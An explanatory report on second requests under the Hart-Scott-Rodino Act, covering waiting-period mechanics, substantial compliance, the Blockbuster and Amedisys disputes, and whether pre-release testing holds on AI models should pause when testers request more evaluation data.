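# Second requests under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act: how a demand for information stops the merger clock, and whether AI release holds should work the same way

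## What a second request is and where it falls in a merger review

A second request is a formal demand for documents, written answers and data that a US antitrust agency sends to companies planning a large merger. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (the HSR Act) requires such companies to notify the government and wait before closing (completing) the deal. The second request arrives during this waiting period, and the companies may not close until they have answered it and a further fixed period has passed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division (DOJ), together "the agencies", enforce the Act. Under the law, both assess whether a merger may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly.

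### Why Congress made merging companies wait

Before 1976 the agencies could seldom challenge a merger before it closed, and lawsuits afterwards took five to six years on average, according to the Antitrust Modernization Commission's *Merger Enforcement* (2006), a staff memorandum for a federal study of the antitrust laws. The government litigated against El Paso Natural Gas for 17 years before winning any relief. A merged company is hard to break up after so long, and courts often declined to try even when an agency could show that the merger was unlawful, as the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* notes.

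Congress considered an automatic stay, which would have kept a challenged deal on hold through a full trial, but dropped the idea because delays of many months might kill most mergers. The Act instead gives the government a limited time to review a deal before it closes. Representative Peter Rodino, one of the three legislators the Act is named after, expected it to cover only about the largest 150 mergers a year. Companies reported 2,006 mergers in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

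### Who files, and who reviews

Whether a deal needs a filing depends on its size. *Unit 2. The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process* (Collins, 2026), a set of class notes for a law course at Georgetown, gives the current thresholds. A deal worth $133.9 million or less needs no filing. A deal worth more than $535.5 million needs one regardless of the companies' size, unless an exemption applies. Between those figures, a deal generally needs a filing if one side has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million. The FTC adjusts these figures every year. The exemptions cover purchases that pose little threat to competition, and *What Is the Premerger Notification Program?* (FTC, 2024) gives the example of an airline buying new jets from a manufacturer. Investors who want no say in running a company may also buy up to 10% of its voting shares without filing.

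Buyer and seller each file, and the buyer normally pays a fee of between $35,000 and $2.46 million in 2026. The filing is fairly limited. It contains the deal contract, financial statements, revenue figures sorted by industry code, and any studies prepared by or for the company's officers or directors that assess the deal's effect on markets and competition. The companies do not have to define a market, calculate market shares or argue that the deal is harmless. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a much longer form. A federal court in Texas struck it down a year later, and the agencies went back to accepting the old form while they consider another revision.

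Both agencies receive every filing, but at most one investigates. Their staffs decide which one through a process called clearance, based mainly on which agency knows the industry or the companies better. For most deals, neither agency wants to investigate. In fiscal 2025, one or the other obtained clearance to open an initial investigation in about 9.7% of deals. When both want a case, they have to negotiate, which leaves less time for the review itself. Collins reports that in extreme cases the negotiation has lasted until the last day of the first waiting period.

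### The initial waiting period

The initial waiting period begins once the filings are complete. It lasts 30 days, or 15 for bankruptcy sales and for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers cash directly to a company's shareholders. Parties who close a deal before the waiting period ends face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each day they are in violation.

According to Collins, the investigating staff usually make their first call seven to ten days after the filing, when up to a third of the month has already passed. They ask the companies to provide a small set of material voluntarily: recent business plans, market research, perhaps a list of competitors, and the names and telephone numbers of the biggest customers. A company may refuse, but a refusal or a slow answer makes a second request almost certain. The companies then present their case for the deal, and the staff spend most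 of the remaining time calling customers.

Customers' opinions carry great weight, at least when the customers are businesses that know the market. Rivals' complaints count for less, because a merger that raises prices tends to help the other sellers in the market. A rival who objects may really fear that the merged firm will become more efficient.

The initial waiting period can end in three ways. The agencies may grant early termination, which lets the parties close before the 30 days are up. They suspended this practice in February 2021 and appear to have resumed it in March 2025. The period may also expire, which leaves the parties equally free to close. Review ends in one of these two ways for all but about 2% of deals. In the remaining cases, the reviewing agency issues a second request, which it must do before the initial waiting period expires.

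A senior official must authorise the request. According to Collins, any one of several findings can prompt it: damaging company documents, serious customer complaints, a market left with four or fewer competitors, or evidence that the two companies are each other's closest rivals. If the staff have found nothing troubling but need a few more weeks to finish their calls, the buyer can withdraw its filing and resubmit it within two business days. This starts a new initial waiting period and may avoid a second request.

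### What the agency asks for

Both agencies publish a model request, which their staff adapt to each deal. The FTC's *Model Second Request* (2024) has 31 numbered specifications, with blanks for the "Relevant Product" and the "Relevant Area". In a merger of two makers of coatings for medical devices, for example, the staff would fill in the coatings and the regions where the companies sell them. The specifications call for documents, written answers and business data.

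The documents come largely from the files of particular employees. The company first hands over its organisation charts and personnel directories so that the staff can see who does what. The model request calls for a complete search of the company, but the FTC invites proposals to narrow it, and in practice the search centres on a list of employees, whom lawyers call custodians. From their files the agency wants business plans, market studies, pricing analyses, records of customers won and lost, and nearly everything written about the merger. The request defines "documents" to include text messages and chats, even on an employee's own phone if the employee used it for work, and "plans" to include tentative proposals that were never adopted. The company must also produce what its board of directors received about the product and the minutes of the board's discussions of it, whoever keeps them.

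The written answers, which lawyers call interrogatory responses, cover information that may not appear in any one file. The company must state its sales in units and dollars, estimate each competitor's market share, explain how it sets prices and name the people who set them. It must list every firm that has entered the market, tried to enter it or left it over roughly the past ten years. It must also explain why it wants the merger and what harm a delay would do. If it expects the merger to cut costs, it must put a dollar value on each saving and explain why it could not achieve the same saving alone. If its records don't contain an answer, it may give its best estimate, labeled as an estimate.

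The data come from the company's own computer systems. The company identifies each database that holds information such as prices, costs, bids or customers, and extracts what the agency wants. That can include individual sales to the largest customers, a random sample of sales to the rest, and a key that explains every field and code. Economists need records this detailed because they try to estimate a merger's effects directly. Majoras (2006), who then chaired the FTC, explained in *Reforms to the Merger Review Process* that the agencies of the 1970s relied much more on market shares, which take far less information to calculate.

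The DOJ's *Model Second Request* (2025) covers largely the same topics and adds some others. For example, the DOJ asks what posts the company's officers and directors have held in other organisations over the past five years, and asks for the company's communications with other parts of the US government about the deal.

Collins, who has also represented companies in these investigations, attributes the breadth of second requests to the fact that the agency may send each party only one. The staff therefore reason that "If you can only ask once, ask for everything". Other causes include the quantity of electronic records that companies now keep. The incentive to ask for everything comes more from the design of the procedure than from the temperament of the staff, so anyone who adopted the procedure in another field would create the same incentive.

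### From the answer to the closing

The law requires a party to reach "substantial compliance" with the request, though not to answer it perfectly, before the final waiting period can start. Companies and the FTC have gone to court over how much is enough and who decides. A party declares that it has substantially complied through a certification, a sworn statement from the official who supervised the response.

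The second waiting period then runs, usually for 30 days, or 10 for cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales. Stopping a legal clock until some event occurs is called tolling. Ordinarily the clock resumes where it stopped, so a party with five days left still has five days left. Under the HSR Act, compliance instead starts a new fixed period, however little of the old one remained when the request arrived.

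The parties commonly sign a timing agreement, a contract with the agency not to complete the merger before an agreed date, which is usually later than the statute requires. Some investigations finish early through a quick look, in which the parties first produce a small set of decisive material and the agency may end the investigation without full compliance.

According to the FTC's public page on merger review, the parties can close when the waiting period ends unless the agency's action leads to a court order stopping the merger. The agency never approves the deal, and the companies may go ahead even if its staff are undecided or have not finished reading. To prevent the closing, the agency must reach a settlement, persuade the companies to abandon the deal, or ask a federal judge for an injunction.

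The judge may grant or refuse a preliminary injunction. In August 2025 the FTC challenged the plan of Edwards Lifesciences, a medical device company, to buy JenaValve Technology for $945 million. The court granted the injunction and the companies abandoned the deal. Earlier that year the FTC had sued to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, but the court ruled against the FTC. The FTC and DOJ still consider that suit worthwhile because it led the companies to sell part of a competing coatings business.

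Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, an agency's failure to act during the waiting period does not bar it from suing later. It would then be trying to undo a merger that had already happened, which is the situation Congress wanted to get away from in 1976.

The government has to act to stop a merger, and the companies have to supply the information it uses to decide whether to act. A second request demands more of that information and extends the statutory waiting period. Apart from going to court, it is the only way an agency can extend the wait on its own authority, and the length of the extension depends partly on how fast the companies respond.

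A similar problem now arises with artificial intelligence. Some governments have set up testing bodies to evaluate AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US center CAISI. CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models for national security risks before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A presidential order of June 2026 directs officials to design a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to selected outside partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Such a scheme might include a release hold, a period after notice to the testing body during which the developer may not, or agrees not to, release the model.

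Should a testing body's demand for evaluation data stop the release clock, as a second request stops the merger clock? Suppose that on the twenty-fifth day of a thirty-day hold, the testers find something they cannot explain. They ask the developer for more evaluation data, meaning test results, logs, further access to the model or other evidence of what it can do and how it behaves. The developer needs two weeks to put the material together. If the clock keeps running, the developer may release the model before the testers have read the material. If the clock stops, the testers can delay a release by asking for more data, and someone has to judge when the developer has provided enough.

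## How the clock stops and starts again

The rules for the merger clock are in section 18a of title 15 of the U.S. Code. Subsection (b) sets the initial waiting period, subsection (e) lets an agency extend it with a second request, and subsection (g)(2) gives a court power over parties who fail to answer. The FTC's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, supply the details and in places go further than the statute.

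### The statute, step by step

Section 18a opens with a rule that, above the size thresholds, "no person shall acquire" another company's shares or assets until the filings are in and the waiting period "has expired". Under subsection (b), the period ends on the thirtieth day after the agencies receive the filings, unless it is extended under one of the other two subsections.

Under subsection (e)(1), an agency can extend the wait with a second request only if it demands the extra information "prior to the expiration of the 30-day waiting period". The regulations treat a written request as effective when the party's parent company receives it. Staff may also give notice by telephone, by email or in person, provided they send written confirmation before the period ends. Each filing party must keep someone reachable during business hours for the whole period, and if that person is abroad, it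 must name a second person in the United States to receive the notice.

Informal questions, such as a phone call from staff to clarify an item on the filing form, do not stop the clock. The agency must clearly label a second request as one and send it to one of the filing parties or to that party's officers, directors, partners, agents or employees. The agencies can use other legal powers to demand documents from customers and competitors, but those demands do not stop the merger clock.

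Subsection (e)(2) allows the agency to extend the waiting period "for an additional period of not more than 30 days" after it receives what it asked for. A party that cannot supply everything may submit what it has with a statement of reasons for the gaps, though how much it may leave out depends on what counts as substantial compliance. On its face, the statute would allow an agency to choose a shorter extension, such as ten days for a simple case, but under the regulation a second request "shall in every instance extend" the period by 30 days from receipt of the response.

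Under the regulation, the waiting period "shall remain in effect" between the request and the response, even though it would otherwise have expired. Parties who close during that time break the same prohibition and risk the same daily penalty as parties who close in the first week. Subsection (e) sets no deadline for the response, so parties who need a year to answer will wait that year and then another 30 days.

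Once those 30 days are running, the period "may be further extended only by the United States district court", on the agency's application under subsection (g)(2). The agency has to show that a party failed substantially to comply with the filing requirement or the second request. If it does, the court "shall extend the waiting period" until the party has substantially complied, and may also order the party to do so. An agency that has received a full response but wants longer to read it cannot get an extension this way. It needs a timing agreement with the parties, or it must ask a court to block the deal.

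### A fresh period rather than a pause

"Tolling" is a loose description of this, since the agency gets a new period after the response and not just the days it had left. *Running of time*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives an example in which an agency sends second requests to both parties on the 26th day of the waiting period. One party responds on the 35th day and the other on the 44th. If the clock had only paused, the four unused days of the original 30 would end the wait on day 48. Under the actual rule, it ends on day 74, 30 days after the second party responds.

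Suppose the agency makes its request on day *d* of a 30-day period. An ordinary pause would give it *d* days before the request and 30 − *d* days after the response, for a total of 30 days no matter when it asks. The HSR rule gives it *d* days before the request and 30 days after the response, for a total of 30 + *d*. Not counting the time spent waiting for the response, the agency therefore gets 40 days if it asks on day 10 and 60 if it asks on day 30.

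Because the agency gets a fresh period after the parties comply, its staff can use the whole first month to find out whether they need the material at all. With an ordinary pause, a request on the last day would be nearly worthless, since staff would have only hours to read what the parties had spent months collecting. They would have to ask early, often before they had heard from customers, and would probably send second requests in some cases that a few more telephone calls would have resolved. The disadvantage for the parties is that they may not learn until the thirtieth day that they have months of work ahead, and the agency loses no reading time by telling them so late.

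If AI testers ask for more evaluation data on day 25 of a 30-day hold, an ordinary pause would leave them five days to study the data once it arrives, while an HSR-style extension would give them 30.

The waiting period after the response to a second request used to be 20 days, according to an older text of the statute in the APECCP database of competition laws. Congress lengthened it in December 2000, and a notice on GovInfo, the federal government's publications site, describes the change as an extension to 30 days "for most transactions". The period for cash tender offers is still 10 days.

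### An ordinary merger, from filing to closing

Suppose a buyer and a seller both file on Monday 2 March 2026. The initial waiting period is due to end at 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on Wednesday 1 April. That day, the agency sends each of them a second request. The buyer certifies substantial compliance on 1 July and the seller on 15 July.

The clock restarts when the slower party has complied. The statute is not entirely clear about this, since it refers to the response of "any person to whom a request is made", but under the regulation the extension runs from the day the agency has everything it requested from all parties. The Federal Trade Commission's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2005) describes the rule in the same way. Thirty days from 15 July is Friday 14 August, and the waiting period ends that night.

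The whole wait lasts 165 days. The agency's statutory time accounts for 60 of them, 30 before the request and 30 after the second certification. The other 105 days, nearly two-thirds of the total, are response time, during which the agency's staff can go on interviewing people and reading whatever has already arrived. The statute guarantees the agency the 60 days even if the parties hand over everything at the last moment.

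The buyer finished responding on 1 July, but the agency had to wait two more weeks for the seller. If the seller had also finished on 1 July, the waiting period would have ended on 31 July, so each day the seller fell behind the buyer delayed both companies by a day.

Small slips can add more time than that. A submission that arrives after 5 p.m. Eastern Time counts as received on the next business day, and a waiting period that would end on a Saturday, Sunday or legal public holiday runs to the next regular business day. If the seller sends its last files at 6 p.m. on 15 July, the agency treats them as received on 16 July. Thirty days later is Saturday 15 August, so the period ends on Monday 17 August, three days later than if the files had arrived by 5 p.m.

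The example also assumes that the agency accepts both certifications. If the agency considers a response deficient, it must promptly notify the party, and the 30 days then run from the date the agency receives a response that complies with the rules. If the seller corrected its response on 5 August, the merger could not close until after 4 September.

### Tender offers and the unwilling seller

Waiting for the slower party works reasonably well when both companies want the merger, because each has a reason to hurry. But a tender offer can be "hostile", meaning that the buyer goes to the target company's shareholders over the objections of its board. A board that opposes the bid has good reason to answer slowly.

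The statute prevents a target from delaying an offer by withholding its filing or its response to a second request. The buyer's filing alone starts the initial waiting period, and the target must file its own form within 15 days, or within 10 if the offer is in cash. If the agency issues a second request, the second waiting period runs from the response of "the acquiring person", regardless of when the target responds. Subsection (g)(2) also forbids a court to extend the waiting period because the target has failed to comply.

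The text does not give a reason for these provisions, but they are very likely meant to stop a hostile target from delaying a takeover indefinitely. If the clock needed the target's answer, the target could use the government's review as a defence by not sending one. The rule covers all tender offers, including those where the buyer pays with its own shares. Among these, only cash offers get the shorter periods of 15 and 10 days. In bankruptcy sales, too, only the buyer's response counts. A bankrupt company is usually a willing seller, so the purpose there is presumably speed.

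The target must still respond to the second request within a reasonable time, and a court may order it to. But the agency may have to decide whether to sue before it has seen the target's files, which could include the best evidence of how closely the two companies compete. Congress accepted this risk so that the target could not block the deal by withholding its response.

Suppose the same deal were a cash tender offer, with the same dates except for the second request. The buyer files on 2 March, and the initial waiting period ends 15 days later, on Tuesday 17 March. A second request on 1 April would be two weeks too late, so in this example the agency issues it on 17 March. The buyer again certifies on 1 July. The waiting period would end ten days later, on Saturday 11 July, but the weekend rule moves the end to Monday 13 July. The seller's response arrives on 15 July, two days after the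 waiting period ended.

| | Ordinary merger | Cash tender offer |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | 2 March, when both have filed | 2 March, when the buyer files |
| Second request, on the last possible day | 1 April | 17 March |
| Buyer certifies | 1 July | 1 July |
| Seller certifies | 15 July | 15 July, with no effect on the clock |
| Waiting period ends | 14 August | 13 July |
| Total wait | 165 days | 133 days |
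| Agency's statutory time | 60 days | 27 days |
| Response time that counts | 105 days | 106 days |

The agency has less than half as much guaranteed time in the tender offer, and it gets two of those 27 days only because a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next business day.

Paramount Skydance's recent hostile bid for Warner Bros. Discovery followed this pattern. Paramount, a film and television company, made a $108.4 billion cash tender offer for Warner, whose board preferred to sell its studio and streaming businesses to Netflix. Paramount filed on 8 December 2025, according to TheWrap's *Department of Justice Reviewing Paramount's Warner Bros. Discovery Bid*, so the initial waiting period ran through 23 December. The DOJ's second request arrived that day, according to Paramount's *Schedule TO/A*, a disclosure to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A later amendment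 includes an interview in which one of Paramount's financial partners confirmed that Paramount had certified compliance on 9 February 2026. The waiting period expired ten days later. The wait had lasted 73 days, of which 25 were the DOJ's statutory time, and the Warner board was still backing Netflix when it ended.

The two bidders then argued over what the expiry meant. In TheWrap's *Paramount Says Warner Bros. Discovery Takeover Bid Has Cleared a US Antitrust Hurdle*, Paramount said there was "no statutory impediment" in the United States to closing, while Netflix's chief legal officer objected that "routine HSR milestones do not signal DOJ approval". Both were correct, because the HSR Act no longer prevented Paramount from buying the shares, but the DOJ had not decided anything. The department has sued to block mergers after the waiting period before, according to Bloomberg's *Paramount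 Says Regulatory Waiting Period for Warner Bid Ends* (2026).

In this case the Department of Justice (DOJ) kept investigating. On 27 February the two companies signed a merger agreement and Paramount dropped the tender offer. The DOJ closed its investigation on 12 June, 113 days after the waiting period expired, having concluded that the merger was unlikely to harm competition. The companies had other reasons not to close in the meantime, since they still needed a vote of Warner's shareholders and approvals abroad, and this gave the DOJ more time than the ten-day period alone.

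### Ending the wait before the response is complete

The agencies can also grant early termination of the waiting period "in individual cases" under subsection (b)(2). They must then publish a notice that neither agency intends to act against the deal within that period.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Termination of waiting period* (1978) treats a second request as a denial of every early termination request then pending. The agencies normally may not end the waiting period until they have received the response to the second request, but they may waive that condition and end the period on their own initiative. The decision takes effect as soon as they notify the parties by email or telephone. The Federal Trade Commission's *Early Termination Notices under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act*, an archived web page, confirms that this happens "in some instances", when the investigating agency decides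 that no further action is needed.

Early termination is worth much more to the parties at this stage than in the first month, when they know the waiting period will end within 30 days. After a second request, the period has no end date until they comply. Suppose the staff in the ordinary merger above conclude by 20 May that the deal is harmless. Without early termination, both companies would still have to finish their responses and then wait another 30 days. If the agencies end the period on 21 May, the companies can close 85 days sooner and stop paying for the document search.

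The difference became important on 4 February 2021, when the FTC, with the DOJ's support, suspended early termination. The FTC attributed the decision to the change of administration and an unprecedented volume of filings, and it called the suspension temporary. For most companies this meant, at worst, waiting out the full initial period. But applied literally, the suspension would have forced a company to finish answering its second request before it could close, even if the agency had no more questions.

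Later that year two FTC officials, Petrizzi and Johnson, explained that the suspension did not apply in at least two circumstances after a second request. One was when the investigation resolved the agency's concerns before the parties had substantially complied. The agencies would still grant early termination then, because the parties otherwise "cannot close their transaction".

The exception left the decision with the agencies. Parties who are sure their merger is harmless can argue for early termination, but they have no right to it. If the agencies do not agree, the parties have to finish the response and certify it.

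## What counts as substantial compliance and who decides

A company that collects hundreds of thousands of documents in a few months will probably miss some. The HSR Act requires only substantial compliance but does not define the term. The agencies had not defined it either, according to Blockbuster's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities by Defendant in Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion* (2005), a brief the video rental chain filed in a dispute with the FTC. The American Bar Association's antitrust section consulted agency staff when it wrote its *Guidance for Federal Merger Investigations and Complying with "Second Requests"* (2000), but it expressly declined to take a view on what counts as substantial compliance.

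### What the statute and the rules require

The term "substantial compliance" reflects a standard found in two subsections of OpenJurist's *15 USC 18a*. Subsection (e)(1) lets a party ask a senior agency official to rule that it has substantially complied, and subsection (g)(2) lets a court extend the waiting period if a party has not substantially complied. Subsection (e)(2) does not use the term. It starts the second waiting period once a party hands over everything requested, or what it has with a statement of reasons for the gaps.

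Read literally, subsection (e)(2) would let a company start the 30 days by sending half the documents and an explanation for the rest. The agency would then have to ask a court for more time. The FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief Pursuant to Section 7A(g)(2) of the Clayton Act* (2005), which opened the Blockbuster case, likewise treats a proper partial submission as starting the period, which a court may extend if the party has not substantially complied. (The HSR Act is section 7A of the Clayton Act, an older antitrust statute.)

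The FTC's rules require a complete response to every item in a second request. A party may submit a partial response with an explanation only if it is "unable to supply a complete response", and it must give its reasons item by item. The second request to Blockbuster also required the company to describe its efforts to find the information and to name the source where the agency could get the full answer. A company whose email archive failed can easily use this option, but one that chose not to search its managers' phones would have more trouble, because it could have searched them.

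The fullest account of what Congress meant is a statement that Representative Rodino put into the congressional record in 1976, which Blockbuster quoted at length. Rodino wanted "a broad and liberal interpretation" that would protect both the government and the companies. He expected the government to ask mostly for data that the companies had already assembled and analysed for their own purposes, which would make long searches rare. In his view, a company could still comply substantially if it withheld privileged material, such as its lawyers' advice, or refused a request for material of "dubious or marginal relevance" or for data it could not compile fairly quickly.

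On this view, the standard restrains the agency as well as the company. The Senate committee put more weight on speed, saying in a passage that Antitrust Modernization Commission staff cite that it wanted to "assure prompt compliance and cooperation". Both Rodino and the committee assumed that requests would be fairly modest. If a company relied on Rodino's statement today to refuse whatever it considered marginal, it would be refusing a good part of the model second request and would have to hope that a judge gave a legislator's remarks enough weight to excuse the refusal.

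### From certification to dispute

The official who signs the certification swears that the response is "true, correct, and complete in accordance with the statute and rules". The oath does not include the word "substantial". But the statute and rules allow a party to explain what it cannot supply, so an official can truthfully certify an incomplete response that lists its gaps.

*After Responding to the Second Request*, a chapter in the American Bar Association's handbook on merger review, describes how the agency's staff then handle the certification. If they accept it, they tell the parties when the waiting period will end. If they reject it, they send a deficiency notice, a letter listing what is missing or wrong. The party can then supply the material, negotiate or contest the notice.

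Staff usually reject a certification if the omissions are more than trivial, according to the law firm Davis Polk's client note *DOJ announces $1.1 million penalty for false second request certification*. That is much stricter than the standard Rodino described.

If a party contests the notice, the two sides disagree about whether the clock is running. Suppose two companies believe their waiting period ends on 14 August, while the agency has rejected one certification and believes the 30 days have not begun. If the companies close on 17 August and a court later sides with the agency, they will have broken the law. If they wait, the agency gets its extra time whether or not it was right. The agency also takes a risk, because a court might find that the response was good enough, and the companies could then close before the staff had reached a decision. The agency therefore has to act before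 the earliest date they might close.

A party can appeal within the agency. The agencies introduced an appeal to uninvolved senior officials in April 2000, and Congress added an appeal to the statute that December. Each agency must name a senior official who has no direct responsibility for reviewing the enforcement recommendation on the deal. That official can decide whether a second request is "unreasonably cumulative, unduly burdensome, or duplicative", and whether the party has substantially complied.

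At the FTC, the General Counsel hears these appeals under a rule reproduced in full in the FTC's *Report to Congress* (2001). The party must first make reasonable efforts to settle the matter with staff, and then send the General Counsel a letter of no more than 500 words. The General Counsel has two business days to set a date for a conference, and must hold it within seven business days of receiving the letter. Each side may submit a memorandum of up to 1,250 words at least three business days before the conference, and the General Counsel decides within three business days after it. Unless the party agrees to a later conference, the process takes at most ten business days, or about two weeks, which is nearly half of a 30-day waiting period.

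The other route is a federal court, where only the agency can apply for an order under subsection (g)(2). Besides ordering compliance and extending the waiting period, the court may grant any other relief it thinks appropriate. The bar association's chapter describes these suits as rare but powerful. Sometimes the prospect of a suit is enough to make a company supply more information. In 2004 the FTC authorised its staff to sue the mining company Arch Coal, which withdrew its certification and supplied more information before the staff filed suit.

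### The Blockbuster dispute

On 28 December 2004, Blockbuster, the largest chain of video rental stores in the United States, announced a cash tender offer for the second largest, Hollywood Entertainment, in a deal worth about $1 billion. Hollywood preferred another buyer, Movie Gallery, and signed a merger agreement with it at $13.25 a share. Blockbuster raised its offer to $14.50 a share, including $3 in Blockbuster shares. Because the offer was no longer all cash, the second waiting period grew from ten days to 30.

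The FTC issued its second request on 12 January 2005, the last day it could. The request ran to 25 single-spaced pages with more than 100 specifications and sub-specifications. Blockbuster answered in 23 days with the equivalent of about 1,900 boxes of documents and 83 CDs of data. One of its senior lawyers certified substantial compliance on 4 February, so by the company's count the waiting period would end on 7 March.

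The argument was over two parts of Specification 17, which asked about prices and other terms at each store. One part asked for rental prices, which the FTC's economists used to estimate the merger's likely effect on competition. More than 60,000 of the roughly 120,000 figures Blockbuster submitted were wrong because of a programming error. On 16 February, FTC staff told Blockbuster that the prices did not match figures in another of its databases. Blockbuster found the error and sent corrected prices on 22 February.

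The other part concerned late fees, and the file the staff had received covered only about 400 of some 4,600 company-owned stores. Blockbuster's lawyers opened their own copy in Microsoft Excel and also saw 400 stores. They then learned that the file was too big for Excel and told the staff to use a database program. The staff replied that they had already tried several. On 1 March Blockbuster delivered two more copies, and the second opened. It had about 873,000 rows, compared with about 65,000 in the original.

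By then the staff had sent two deficiency notices, both dated 24 February. On 1 March they offered to stop pursuing the deficiencies if Blockbuster extended the waiting period to 24 March, or to five business days before Hollywood's shareholders voted on the Movie Gallery deal, whichever came first. Blockbuster instead appealed to the General Counsel on 2 March and lost on 3 March. The FTC sued on 4 March. In its *Motion for Order Pursuant to Section 7A(g)(2) of the Clayton Act* (2005), it asked only for time to determine whether the merger was lawful.

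The FTC argued that all the statistical work its staff had done with the wrong prices was useless. If the clock had started on 4 February, the staff would have the correct prices for only 13 of their 30 days and the full late fees for only six. The FTC wanted Blockbuster to certify again and wait another 30 days.

Blockbuster replied that a response is good enough if it lets the agency decide whether to challenge the deal. It said that the two items made up less than 1% of the electronic data it had supplied, and that the errors were innocent and it had corrected them promptly. Its own economists had rerun their price analysis within two days of getting the corrected data, and the FTC's economists, who had already built their models, could presumably do the same. The company also complained that the staff had taken almost three weeks to report the trouble with the late-fee file, although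 the rules require prompt notice.

The 1% figure is not very persuasive, because a response can be 99% complete and still lack the one table an investigation depends on, and the staff had listed Specification 17 as a priority. But the FTC's evidence of harm was also fairly weak. Its economist Michael Vita told the court only that the faulty data "might" prevent a fully reliable analysis by the deadline, which was then three days away. AI testers would face the same problem if a developer sent them a large, mostly accurate set of logs with errors in the one test they most wanted to examine.

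The two sides also disagreed about the remedy. Subsection (g)(2) requires the court to extend the waiting period "until there has been substantial compliance". Blockbuster had supplied the correct data by 1 March, so on its reading the subsection no longer supported an extension. Any further time would have to come from the court's general power to grant other relief, and the FTC would have to prove that it needed the time. If that is right, a company can correct a serious error near the end of the period and leave the staff only a few days to start again. On the FTC's reading, one bad file can delay a merger by a month, even if the staff have had everything else from the start.

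The docket in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Blockbuster, Inc* (2005) shows that the parties settled on 9 March, the day before the hearing, so Judge Ellen Segal Huvelle never had to choose between their positions. Blockbuster agreed not to buy any interest in Hollywood before the end of 21 March. Shonka (2005), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Blockbuster Inc*, told the judge in a letter for the FTC that neither side conceded its position.

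The agreed date was about halfway between Blockbuster's date of 7 March and the FTC's requested date of 1 April. It was three days earlier than the latest date in the offer FTC staff made on 1 March, so the FTC gained no more time by suing than it had been willing to accept without a lawsuit.

Earlier cases had not settled the standard either. The FTC sued Dana Corporation in 1981, but the two sides resolved the dispute before the court ruled. In 1988 a court found that McCormick & Company had not substantially complied, but according to Blockbuster, the court did not discuss the test or identify what was missing.

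### Amedisys and the false certification

Unlike Blockbuster, Amedisys allegedly knew about the errors in its response when it certified. Amedisys provides nursing and hospice care in patients' homes. The insurer UnitedHealth agreed in June 2023 to buy it for $3.3 billion, and the DOJ sent both companies second requests that August. Amedisys certified its response on 18 December.

The Justice Department's *United States, et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Incorporated, et al* (2025) describes several gaps in Amedisys's document production. An archiving system fault had left the company without about a month of emails from the merger negotiations. It had produced no paper documents from any custodian, although its former chief executive had recently published a book that mentioned his copious handwritten notes. Without telling the DOJ, it had also decided not to collect text messages from more than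 half of its custodians. Its certification included no statement of reasons for any of these gaps.

The DOJ found the gaps itself and confronted Amedisys. Over the next eight months the company produced more than 2.5 million additional documents, more than it had produced before certifying. One was a text message in which an executive described UnitedHealth as locking up the market in many places. Amedisys certified again on 26 August 2024, 252 days after its first certification.

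In November 2024 the DOJ sued to block the merger and to penalise Amedisys for its first certification. Officers and directors, as well as the company, can be liable for the daily civil penalty. The statute set the maximum at $10,000, and the inflation-adjusted figure of $53,088 was likely to rise to $54,540 in 2026, according to JD Supra's *2026 Updates to HSR and Interlocking Directorate Thresholds*.

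A company can incur the penalty without closing a deal too early. UnitedHealth and Amedisys had not closed theirs, but the DOJ treated Amedisys as in violation on every day between the two certifications. Davis Polk calculated that Amedisys faced a penalty of more than $13 million at the rate that then applied. In August 2025, Amedisys settled for $1.1 million and antitrust training for its executives, and the two companies agreed to sell at least 164 home health and hospice locations. The DOJ said it accepted less than the maximum because Amedisys had agreed to take corrective action and a settlement avoided the cost and risk of a trial.

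The penalty comes to about $4,400 a day, or 0.03% of the price of the deal. A sum that small seems unlikely to deter a company that badly wanted to start the clock. Even at the current maximum, 30 days of violation would cost about $1.6 million. The delay probably mattered more to the two companies than the penalty, since the second certification came more than eight months after the first.

Amedisys could easily have avoided the penalty, at least over the lost emails, by submitting a statement of reasons. The DOJ alleged that the company had sworn its response was complete without disclosing what was missing. A statement of reasons would have made the oath more accurate, though the DOJ might still have rejected the response, especially over text messages that the company could have collected. A party that hides a gap risks a penalty on top of the deficiency notice it would risk by admitting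 the gap.

### How each side can use the clock

An agency pays nothing for the company's search, so it has little reason to keep a second request short. A long request also gives staff more places to find a deficiency, which they can trade for time. Staff offered to drop Blockbuster's deficiencies in exchange for an extension of about two and a half weeks, which shows that they mainly wanted time. They could still say, with some justification, that they were only asking for the days they had lost to the faulty data.

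J. Robert Kramer of the DOJ and Susan Creighton, then of the FTC, told the Antitrust Modernization Commission that very large productions burden agency staff too. Irrelevant documents slow the review, and once the parties certify compliance, the staff have only 30 days to finish reading. This burden probably restrains the agencies' requests a little. But a missing document could lose them a case, which is worse than wasting some weeks on irrelevant ones.

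A party can speed things up by certifying early and refusing any extension, which leaves the agency 30 days to sue or let the deal proceed. According to the bar association's chapter, lawyers regard this as a hardball tactic because the staff have to assume they will end up in court, so they start drafting papers for a restraining order instead of discussing the deal with the companies. The staff may also read the certification more strictly and send a longer deficiency notice. Rushing also leads to mistakes, and Blockbuster's 23-day response may be an example.

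Majoras wrote in 2006, a year after the Blockbuster case, that parties rarely use the 30-day clock to force a decision. The small number of lawsuits over compliance fits her account, because a party in no rush to close has little reason to fight about when the clock started. But this evidence is indirect, since a company can also press the agency to decide by submitting a response whose compliance nobody disputes.

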